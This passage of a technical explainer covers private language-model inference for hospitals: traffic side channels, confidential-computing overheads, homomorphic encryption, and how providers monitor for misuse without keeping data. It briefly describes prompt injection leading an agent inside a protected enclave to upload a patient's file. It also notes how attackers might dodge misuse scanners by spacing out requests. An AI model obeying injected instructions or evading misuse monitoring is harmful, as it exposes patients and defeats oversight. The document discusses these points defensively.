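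The 100% figure is uncertain because the test included at most 11,716 unrelated questions. A run without false alarms on that many questions doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two false alarms, but the attack would have at most a 20% chance of catching the relevant one. The eavesdropper must also choose a topic in advance and train the attack on the model in question, and the attack doesn't recover the text. Still, the topic alone may be enough to expose a patient in a hospital or small clinic, where a sign that someone is asking about HIV treatment could point to a particular person.

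An observer may be able to learn the topic of an encrypted answer even when the model runs in a TEE, since the answer has to leave the protected area and cross the operator's network. Apple, Google and Meta use relays to hide a phone's address, which helps because an observer near the server may then learn the topic without learning who asked.

McDonald and Bar Or evaluated three defences, and each made the attack less accurate without stopping it:

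- *Random padding* adds meaningless text of varying length to each message. It costs little, since 16 extra bytes per message come to about 6.4 kilobytes for a 400-token answer, but it leaves the timing unchanged.
- *Batching* sends several tokens together. If the model needs 50 milliseconds per token, groups of ten make the text appear in half-second jumps and delay the first words by 450 milliseconds.
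- *Packet injection* mixes in dummy messages at random times, which uses more network capacity.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text to their streamed messages. A stricter defence would hold back the answer until it was complete and pad it to one of a few standard sizes. The observer would then learn only the approximate length and the total time, but a doctor would wait about 20 seconds before seeing any of a 400-token answer.

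In a confidential deployment, the software has to pad network messages inside the protected area, before encrypting them. The host can also see the size and timing of transfers between the processor and the GPU, which this padding doesn't change.

### Who checks for misuse?

Model providers search prompts for signs of misuse, such as attempts to build malware. If a provider can't read its customers' prompts, it needs another way to detect misuse.

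Automated software can check a single request and then discard the text, but OpenAI and Anthropic both consider this insufficient for their most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and detection tools in another. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may indicate an attack. Someone using a stolen password may also make requests that look normal one at a time. To connect requests, the monitoring software needs access to earlier ones, so somebody has to store them.

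Anthropic first decided to store prompts and answers itself. Starting with its model Fable 5, it kept them for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had *zero data retention*, under which a provider discards both after processing. The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change.

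In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative called *Private Safety Processing*. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the content even when making that decision, though a customer who wants to appeal may share it.

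Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, announced in September, also leave the stored records with the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The customer's own staff then review what the systems flag. A public beta opened on 23 November 2026.

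Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remains and only where the data is stored has changed. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the records in occasional 15-minute sessions. Anthropic receives an alert but has no access to the related data.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
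|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys |
| What the provider learns | category and severity of an alert | that there is an alert, without the content |
| Who investigates | the customer | the customer |
| Known exceptions | images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review | uploaded files, batch results and managed agent sessions, among others |

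The exceptions for Anthropic's system apply to its own platform and come from Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

These arrangements restrict what the provider's staff can see, which is not the guarantee a TEE gives. The scanning software has to decrypt the records to search them, so the customer's key can't protect the text from that software. Neither company said in its announcement that the scan runs in an attested environment. The Next Web objected in August that no outsider could check OpenAI's central claim until the company published the white paper promised for September. The hospital should ask both companies for proof of which program holds the decrypted text.

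False alarms are another difficulty. A hospital's infectious-disease team might ask about dangerous viruses every day. If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, it has to choose between suspending doctors on little evidence and waiting while a real attacker continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported that few details were available on how the system would handle such errors.

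Anthropic's design makes customers responsible for investigation, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that they now have to staff the alert queue. The article also notes that Anthropic never argued that 30 days was the necessary period and didn't disclose how long a window it analyses, so customers can't judge whether an attacker could escape detection by spacing out requests.

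The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Exame adds that the customer's staff can't directly read the encrypted safety records either. To find out what happened, the hospital will probably need its own readable logs, which it must also protect.

Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen password. If the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them that they have been detected. Anthropic also gets a copy, which reduces this problem, but it can't see the evidence behind the alert.

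A provider could combine monitoring with confidential computing by running the scanner inside the protected area and letting out only its alerts. An alert with 16 possible categories and 4 levels of severity carries at most log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits, far too little to contain a patient note. But what those bits reveal depends on the scanner's rules. If the provider can secretly add a rule that flags any prompt containing a certain patient's name, every alert under that rule reveals that somebody asked about her. Outsiders would therefore have to inspect the scanner like the rest of the attested software. However, attackers could learn from a published scanner which patterns to avoid, so a provider will want to keep at least part of it secret. A trusted auditor could inspect that part instead, as with secret serving software.

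### The model still reads the text

Even if all the assumptions about the operator hold, the model inside the TEE reads plaintext, so prompt injection works just as it would on an ordinary server. If an injected instruction makes the agent upload a patient's file, the file leaves over an encrypted connection, so the cloud operator's network filters can't inspect its contents. The hospital needs to apply its egress rules where the request can be checked before it is encrypted.

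Confidential computing also does not protect text that the agent sends out for legitimate reasons. When the agent searches the web for a rare drug interaction, the search company receives the query, and neither the TEE nor the attestation report limits what patient information the query contains.

A TEE also does not prevent a clerk from seeing a psychiatric note, so the system still needs the role check in front of the document store.

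## What confidential computing costs in speed

Confidential computing hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 with all the data already in the GPU's memory, and it took 0.12% longer with confidential computing on. The GPU has nothing left to decrypt once the data is in its memory. However, a separate test of memory access ran about 9% slower.

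Most of the slowdown comes from communication. On the B300, encrypting the copies between the processor and the GPU cut a single program's copying speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog ran a range of ordinary GPU programs on an H100 and found a similar pattern. Copies took 5.8 times as long on average, while computation on the GPU took 0.5% longer.

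Commands also take longer. For each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the processor sends the GPU a command through an encrypted channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slowed direct copies by 11% to 18% and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

### How CUDA graphs reduce the cost

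Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs in pairs that shared the same host, disks and GPUs and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while stock software and unsuitable configurations lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs took 10% to 13% longer.

Part of the difference between 3% and 40% comes from how the software sends its commands. During decode, the processor submits a long series of short operations for every token. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one decode step for a batch of eight answers generated together. The step has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final one that scores the possible next tokens, for a total of 181 commands. When the processor sent them separately, a step took 2,644 microseconds without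 protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.41 times as long.

A *CUDA graph*, a feature of NVIDIA's programming system, records such a series once so that a single command can start all of it. With the whole step in one graph, the times were 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds, a ratio of 1.04. The graph saves little time on an unprotected GPU because the processor can usually send the next command before that GPU has finished the current operation.

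Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the roughly 12 extra microseconds per command, but over 181 commands that accounts for only 2,172 of the 3,714 microseconds that protection added. Idle time on the GPU can't explain all of the remaining 1,542. Even if the GPU sat idle during every command, the step would take 5,342 microseconds (2,500 for the operations and 181 × 15.7 = 2,842 for the commands), about 1,000 less than the measured time. Commands may take longer in a long series than in isolation. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured about 31 per command in an eight-GPU set-up, but the decode test used one GPU. Whatever the cause, the graph cut the extra time from 3,714 microseconds to 89.

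Serving software rarely gets the full benefit. According to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. In their test with a model of 9 billion weights and a batch of eight, vLLM's throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, as each step took about 2.3 milliseconds longer. That extra time stays roughly constant as larger batches lengthen the steps, so Asad and Grunseid expect a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

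### Copies that hold up the next step

Yin and Wang explain vLLM's slowdown differently. They ran it on a B300 with CUDA graphs on, a model of 27 billion weights and 128 requests at once. Protection raised the time per token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds each, 185 commands would account for only about 2.2 of the extra 8.7 milliseconds. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of the delay to six small copies per step, which each took about 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03 and together added 8.1 milliseconds. The two studies used different GPUs, models and batch sizes, so each explanation may be right for its own case.

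Rewriting the copies saved at most one millisecond, but changing the schedule helped much more. Normally, the processor prepares the next step while the tokens from the previous one are still being copied back to it. On a protected GPU, one program's copies go through a narrow channel one at a time, and the processor waits for each to finish, so this overlap is lost. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect in SGLang, another serving program, with a model of 8 billion weights and 64 requests. Throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

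One remedy is to switch off the overlap, which raised vLLM's throughput on the protected B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected server would normally use the overlap, and with it reached 4,522. For a hospital deciding whether to pay for protection, the relevant loss is therefore about 9%, down from 21%. Yin and Wang put the remaining loss at about 1% because they compared the protected server with an unprotected one that also had the overlap switched off, which reached 4,153.

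Another remedy keeps the overlap by moving the wait to a separate thread, so the main program can continue. With this and other patches, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of under 1% on one GPU. However, they tested the patches on a model with 72 billion weights, where a fixed delay matters less than on the 8-billion-weight model that lost 39%. They also report that in one case the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. Yin and Wang's version still lost 8% on the B300 with 512 requests, but their access to the machine ended before they could repeat the run.

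This change was not yet standard in serving programs when Asad and Grunseid tested them, so the hospital should ask its supplier for measurements of the version it will use.

### Traffic between GPUs

A large model often needs several GPUs that each hold part of every layer. The GPUs have to combine their results after each layer, and better scheduling doesn't remove the time spent encrypting that traffic. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model of 229 billion weights, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight, so in this case using fewer GPUs lowered the hardware cost per token as well as the speed loss.

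These figures come from prompts of 1,024 tokens with answers of 2,048. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. During prefill, the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once, so they have to wait for the link. During decode, they exchange results for only one token per request at each step. A long answer has many of these steps, so the delay during prefill has less effect on the overall loss.

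Confidential computing may slow typical traffic by more than 3%, because the average request in the year-long trace of one company's platform had a much longer prompt and a much shorter answer. In the tests by Asad and Grunseid closest to that pattern, the slowdown was 3.9% with 4,096 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, and 12.6% with about 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The second test used a different split of the model across four GPUs, with some optimisations switched off.

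Training involves even more exchange between GPUs. With confidential computing, two models trained with 16-bit numbers took 11% and 13% longer per step. With 8-bit numbers, the larger figure rose to 24%, which the headline range of 10% to 13% leaves out. Asad and Grunseid attribute the increase to 8-bit steps being shorter, which makes communication a larger share of each step. But in their table, the unprotected 8-bit step was longer than the unprotected 16-bit step (14.5 seconds versus 13.95), which doesn't fit that explanation.

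### Why the published figures disagree

Most other measurements come from NVIDIA's previous generation, the H100 and H200. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss below 7% for most queries. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of an H100 and of models that run entirely on Intel processors. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes a private chat service built on a rented H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) presents tests of an H100 under a steady stream of requests.

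| Study | Hardware | Model | Batch or load | Input tokens | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, stock SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | not stated | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | 1,024 | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 | about 3% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, default vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | about 1,000 | 26% |
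| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | 1–64 | 128 | 63–35% as published |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 or H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | varied | 6.9% or 8.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama-3-8B | 1 or 128 | 128 or 1,024 | about 12% or 0% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 | 3 or 32 billion weights | 1–128 | 256 | 22% or 0.3% as published |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B or Qwen3-30B | 10 or 5 requests per second | not stated | 15.0% or 17.5% |
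| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2-7B | varied | varied | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, TDX or SGX | Llama2, 7–70 billion weights | varied | varied | under 10% |

Some of the differences come from how the papers calculate percentages. Wang and colleagues published throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided by the protected throughput. Dividing by the unprotected throughput gives the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table. Schambach and colleagues probably also divided by the protected throughput, because they report a throughput overhead of 35.0% with the largest batch, where the time between tokens grew by 35.2%. A 35% longer interval reduces throughput by only 26%, so their overhead range of 63% to 35% probably corresponds to a loss of about 39% to 26%.

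That is still far more than the 8.8% that Zhu and colleagues measured with the same model on the same type of GPU. Their server produced 133 tokens per second without protection and 121 with it, so protection added 0.7 milliseconds to the 7.5 that each token took. Schambach and colleagues used 8-bit numbers and a faster serving program. If these halved the time per token, the same 0.7 milliseconds would add about 19%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as how often each program communicates with the GPU.

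This effect also explains why older measurements can show smaller losses than newer ones. Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss with a model of 70 billion weights on an H100, but their server produced only 2.5 tokens per second. At 400 milliseconds per token, a delay of one millisecond adds only 0.25%. Yin and Wang found that a workload that lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300.

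Larger batches and longer inputs usually reduce the percentage overhead, because the GPU computes for longer between communications. Biderman and colleagues, however, found that the overhead increased significantly at batches of 32 and above, and they don't explain why.

The measured slowdown also depends on load. Wang and colleagues report that protection delayed the first token by 22% to 28%, but they sent ten requests per second to a Mistral server that completed only about 1.5 per second in another of their tests. They label the average delays as 280 and 341 seconds, so the requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. Their other test is more useful for planning. With the larger model, the protected server stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests and the unprotected one at 40. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a first estimate.

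On the Intel processors, TDX reduced speed by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with a bare machine, but by only 3.0% to 7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The second comparison is more relevant to a hospital that would rent a virtual machine anyway. The time per token rose by up to 20%. A model that needed two processors ran 12% to 24% slower under TDX, and the overhead reached 230% under SGX.

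Many of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells private inference. Most of the team behind the 2024 study also worked for Phala, and the study had grants from the companies io.net and IOG. Intel gave Chrapek and colleagues hardware and financial support. Schambach's team includes employees of Scontain, whose software is part of the system the team tested. The lowest slowdown figures therefore need independent confirmation, but commercial interest doesn't explain the high ones, which the companies published about their own field.

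### Costs outside the benchmarks

Throughput tests usually begin after the model has loaded and the client has verified the machine. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not measure start-up or attestation. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation at 1.16 seconds, with the verifier on the same machine and Intel's certificates already stored there. Biderman and colleagues contacted verification services at Azure and NVIDIA, which took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. That would add 10% to 29% to a 21-second answer, but a doctor who asks ten questions over one connection has this delay only once.

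Loading a model can take much longer under confidential computing. On a protected B300, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens several encrypted copying channels in advance. They don't report a loading time for an unprotected GPU, so part of the 287 seconds may be due to the loader itself. A hospital would have this wait at start-up and again each time it switches models.

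Protection also slows transfers of the key-value cache. When Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GiB of saved cache for each request, protection raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off the overlap brought it down to 413 milliseconds. The slowdown between machines is harder to fix. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. At those speeds, the 10 GiB cache of a long patient file takes 3.6 seconds to move instead of 0.3.

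None of these studies compares the rental price of a protected GPU with that of an unprotected one. Chrapek and colleagues compare protected GPUs with protected CPUs, using Google's prices for spare capacity. For Llama2-7B with small batches and short inputs, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. At a batch size of 128 the costs were equal, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. A CPU may therefore be cheaper for a small model with few users.

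To estimate its own bill, the hospital can combine the provider's surcharge with the loss of throughput:

cost per token, protected ÷ unprotected = (1 + surcharge) / (1 − throughput loss)

If confidential computing carries a 10% surcharge, a server that loses 3% of its throughput costs 13% more per token, and one that loses 39% costs 80% more. Both increases are small compared with the slowdowns of up to 10,000 times that Chrapek and colleagues cite for fully homomorphic encryption.

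## Running a model on homomorphically encrypted data

A TEE decrypts the prompt before the model processes it, so the prompt's secrecy depends on the hardware. *Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) removes that step. Dr Weber's client encrypts her question with a secret key that never leaves the hospital. The rented server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the answer. An operator who attaches an interposer to the server's memory modules therefore copies only encrypted data.

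For any function f that the server computes and any input x, such a scheme satisfies

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) ≈ f(x)

Some schemes make the two sides exactly equal. Most work on language models uses *CKKS*, which allows small errors in exchange for fast arithmetic on fractions.

Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, state that an operator who holds the encrypted data and all the keys the server needs cannot feasibly tell that data from encryptions of zero. This guarantee assumes that a well-studied mathematical problem is hard and that it's safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself.

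### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

An encrypted message, or *ciphertext*, has two parts, a and b. The client chooses a at random and computes

b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

where s is the secret key, m the message, e a small random error and Q a very large number, the *modulus*. In practice a, b, s, m and e are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, but the equation works the same way for single numbers. To decrypt, the client computes b + a·s, which leaves m + e. Without the error, anyone who knew a few of the messages could find s with ordinary algebra.

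To add two ciphertexts, the server adds their parts. The result decrypts to m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, so the errors add up too. Multiplying b₁ + a₁·s by b₂ + a₂·s produces a term with s². The server needs an *evaluation key*, which contains an encrypted s², to turn the result back into two parts. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim et al., 2025) puts the evaluation keys for a typical machine-learning workload at 10 to 50 GB. The client has to supply these keys before the server can start.

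CKKS stores fractions as whole numbers by multiplying them by a scaling factor. With a factor of 1,000, the numbers 1.5 and 2.25 become 1,500 and 2,250. Their product is 3,375,000, so the server divides by 1,000 and gets 3,375, which stands for 3.375. This division also makes the modulus about 1,000 times smaller. A ciphertext therefore has a limited number of *levels*, and each multiplication uses one.

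One ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers in separate *slots*. With the settings used by Jayashankar and colleagues, it can take up about 24 MB, compared with 64 KB for the same numbers stored unencrypted at two bytes each. Every addition or multiplication applies to all the slots at once. The server can't pick out a single slot, but it can *rotate* the whole list by a chosen number of places.

These three operations are enough for a dot product, the sum of products that makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose the client encrypts (1, 2, 3, 4) and the model's weights are (2, 0, 1, 1):

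| Step | Contents of the slots |
|---|---|
| Encrypted input | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Multiply by the weights | 2, 0, 3, 4 |
| Rotate that result by two places | 3, 4, 2, 0 |
| Add the last two lists | 5, 4, 5, 4 |
| Rotate the sum by one place | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| Add the last two lists | 9, 9, 9, 9 |

Every slot now contains 1×2 + 2×0 + 3×1 + 4×1 = 9, and only the client can read it. The server used one level, for the multiplication. Each rotation doubles the number of terms in the sum, so a list of 4,096 numbers needs only 12 rotations.

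A model multiplies whole matrices, and the time this takes depends on *packing*, the choice of which number goes into which slot. The server can read the weights, but it still has to convert them into polynomials that match the slots. For Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the converted weights would take 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns.

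In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) first adapted a packing method from a smaller model. With that method, preparing the weights took 28 of the 44 seconds the server spent on matrix multiplication in a typical layer. They then designed one that lets the server reuse each prepared weight for several ciphertexts. The new method and matching GPU programs cut the time for all 32 layers from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

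### Bootstrapping

With Kanpak and Unat's settings, a ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row, far fewer than a complete model needs. *Bootstrapping* makes further multiplications possible without decrypting the data.

The server starts with a ciphertext whose modulus has shrunk to a small value q and treats it as if it still had the original large modulus. The ciphertext would then decrypt to m + q·k, where k is an unknown whole number. To remove the multiple of q, the server computes a polynomial that approximates a sine wave with period q, which has the same value at m + q·k as at m. Near zero a sine wave is almost a straight line, so the result is almost proportional to m, and the server only has to rescale it.

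Bootstrapping restores levels but not accuracy. It adds a small error, and evaluating its polynomial uses up many of the restored levels.

Bootstrapping is by far the slowest of the basic operations. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. In a separate test, they found that one bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds on a B200 GPU. At that rate, bootstrapping would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds that the whole prompt took on one B200.

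### What is hard in a transformer layer

Each layer of a model like Llama first normalises its input, i.e. scales the numbers to a standard size. It then multiplies them by weight matrices to get the queries, keys and values for attention, and compares the queries with the keys. It normalises the result again and passes it through more matrices and an *activation function*, a curve that the model applies to each number.

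Multiplying by the weight matrices takes relatively little compute because only one factor is encrypted. Comparing queries with keys takes more because both are encrypted. The remaining steps need square roots, exponentials and division, which CKKS lacks, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials.

A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential function eˣ. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.625, close to the correct 1.649, but at x = 4 it gives 13 instead of 54.6. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more levels and more time.

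*Softmax* is the step that turns a list of match scores into shares that add up to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ)

Ordinary software first subtracts the largest score to keep the exponentials small. Finding that score requires comparisons, which take a lot of computation in CKKS, so Fan and colleagues instead subtract a fixed bound that they measured in advance. This leaves the shares unchanged because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

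The method then divides the scores by a power of two to bring them into a narrow range, and undoes the division after computing the exponentials. Squaring all the shares and dividing each square by the sum of the squares has the same effect as doubling the scores. If two scores give shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum of 0.52 gives 0.69 and 0.31. Most layers need two such rounds, but the last layer needs five.

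Division takes up much of the time during decode. With one new token per step, a softmax needs only one reciprocal, 1/x, for each attention head, but a CKKS operation takes about as long for one slot as for all of them. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that functions such as softmax and normalisation took over 70% of decode time in an earlier system. Fan and colleagues measured prefill with 128 tokens sharing the slots and found that matrix multiplication took about half the time.

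ROSETTA therefore combines CKKS with a second scheme, *TFHE*, which encrypts one number at a time and can look up a function's value in a table. On a server processor, the exponentials and the reciprocal for 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone and 57.9 seconds in TFHE alone. Computing the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE took 22.2 seconds.

A single lookup table, with only about 2,048 entries, is too coarse for this purpose. An older combination of the two schemes that used one table more than doubled the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Yu and colleagues split the range into four segments, each with its own table, and perplexity rose by 1.4%.

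### Outliers

Language models occasionally produce numbers far larger than the rest, so the server has to choose polynomials that are accurate over a range that includes them. It can't use a faster polynomial for the ordinary values because it can't tell which encrypted values are large. Bootstrapping also loses precision quickly when its inputs fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced the outliers without retraining the model. Some outliers appear when the model first processes certain special tokens, so they put such tokens before every prompt. These tokens contain nothing private, so the server can compute their cache entries once, without encryption. The largest input to the normalisation step fell from 2,244 to 7.65.

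Other outliers always appear in the same few positions. The team spread them out by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which is different from rotating slots. For example, rotating the vector (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length but a smaller maximum. The adjacent weights can absorb the rotation, so the model's output stays the same.

This approach depends on measuring typical values in advance. Fan and colleagues found similar ranges in Wikipedia articles and general web text, and extended each range by a factor of 1.2 for safety. Patient notes full of abbreviations and lab values may produce different ranges. If a value falls outside the expected range, the polynomial can give a badly wrong result, and the operator can't detect this by inspecting the value because it is encrypted. The hospital should therefore test the polynomial version of the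 model on its own unencrypted notes, on its own machines, before relying on it.

The approximations do little harm within the expected range. Replacing the functions with polynomials raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted test. The preprint leaves the encrypted perplexity blank, but three encrypted runs on one 128-token prompt all produced the expected next token.

### Choosing the next token

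At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. On an ordinary server, the software picks a token and feeds it back into the model. An FHE server can't read the scores, so either the client or an encrypted computation has to pick the token.

If the client chooses the next token, the server sends it the encrypted scores for the possible tokens. The client decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back. This exchange repeats for every token of the answer.

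Kanpak and Unat built a system that keeps this loop on the server. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying this list by the table of token representations gives the chosen token's representation, still encrypted. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the list (0, 1, 0) selects the second row. The server has to process the whole table every time, or the operator could tell which row it used.

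With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, letting the client choose each token saved only 2.2% of the server's time and kept the client online for 4.7 hours to produce 16 tokens. Kanpak and Unat argue that this defeats the purpose of handing over the computation. Their objection is fair for a phone, but the hospital's client is a program on a machine that runs all day anyway. A client that chooses the tokens can also stop when the answer is complete. A server that chooses them under encryption can't detect the end of an answer, so somebody has to fix the number of tokens beforehand.

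Approximation errors can also change which token is chosen when the two best scores are close. In a test with a very small model, the encrypted loop produced the same tokens as the ordinary model for prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, except at 48, where the first token was different.

### How long an answer takes

The published timings cover different parts of the work:

| Source | Model | GPUs | Encrypted input | First token | Each later token |
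|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 128 tokens | 43 s | not reported |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 62 s | not reported |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 370 s | not reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 366 s | not reported |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 33 s |
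| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 32 tokens | 4,630 s | 544 s |

Older papers give two other times for the work of Jayashankar's group. Park and colleagues cite both and attribute them to an early version, which took 134 seconds on eight B200s and 295 seconds on eight H100s. The conference version of September 2026 reduced these times to 43 and 62 seconds on the same types of GPU, so better software made the run on H100s almost five times faster.

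Two teams using different software got times within about 1% of each other on a single H100, which makes those results unusually good evidence. But 128 tokens is only about a hundred words, a small fraction of the average request in the year-long trace of one company's platform.

Park and colleagues estimated their figures by timing one layer, at 2.66 seconds for the prompt and 1.03 seconds for each later token, and multiplying by 32. Layers can differ, but data from Fan and colleagues suggest that this method is reasonable. Multiplying their time for one middle layer by 32 gives 356 seconds, and the full run took 366. Park and colleagues' estimates also leave out token selection. This omission matters little if the client selects the tokens, because a network round trip is short compared with the estimated 33 seconds per token. The time for Llama-3-8B in *MOAI (2026)* is also an estimate,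 because it adds up separate measurements and omits small operations.

GPT-2 small is over fifty times smaller than Llama-2-7B, yet each token took far longer. One reason is that each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds in Kanpak and Unat's tests, compared with 19.5 milliseconds in Jayashankar and colleagues' tests on the same type of GPU. The settings differ, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But each later token needed 1,072 bootstraps, which took about 395 of its 544 seconds, so a faster library would probably help a lot. The model had random weights, which affects the text but not the timing, because the server performs the same operations whatever the weights are.

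With the times from Park and colleagues, an answer of 500 tokens takes

85 s + 499 × 33 s = 16,552 s ≈ 4.6 hours

An ordinary server that needs 50 milliseconds per token would finish in under half a minute. The encrypted answer also occupies eight GPUs throughout, using about 37 GPU-hours, which would cost about 37 dollars at a rental price of one dollar per GPU-hour. Yu's team estimates that its combination of schemes generates tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as an earlier system. If the same gain applied here, Dr Weber would still wait more than two hours.

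On one B200, the 128-token prompt took 241 seconds to process when encrypted and 0.02 seconds when unencrypted, about 12,000 times as long. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 CKKS-based systems in *SoK* and also put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude. They conclude that encrypted inference with large models now works in principle but remains impractical for many applications where a person is waiting for the output.

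Chips built specifically for FHE might narrow the gap. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with three such designs, CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon. The GPUs came close to CraterLake's speed, but the fastest version of Cinnamon was 4.4 times faster than the GPUs on average. The figures for all three designs come from simulations. If a real chip achieved the same 4.4-fold speedup on Llama-3-8B, the first token would still take about 10 seconds.

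FHE is closer to practical use for short tasks that don't generate text. BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model that can classify text, processed 128 encrypted tokens in 8.8 seconds on eight B200s, with the same accuracy as the unencrypted version. A hospital could use such a model to sort short referral letters by urgency overnight.

### When only part of the work is encrypted

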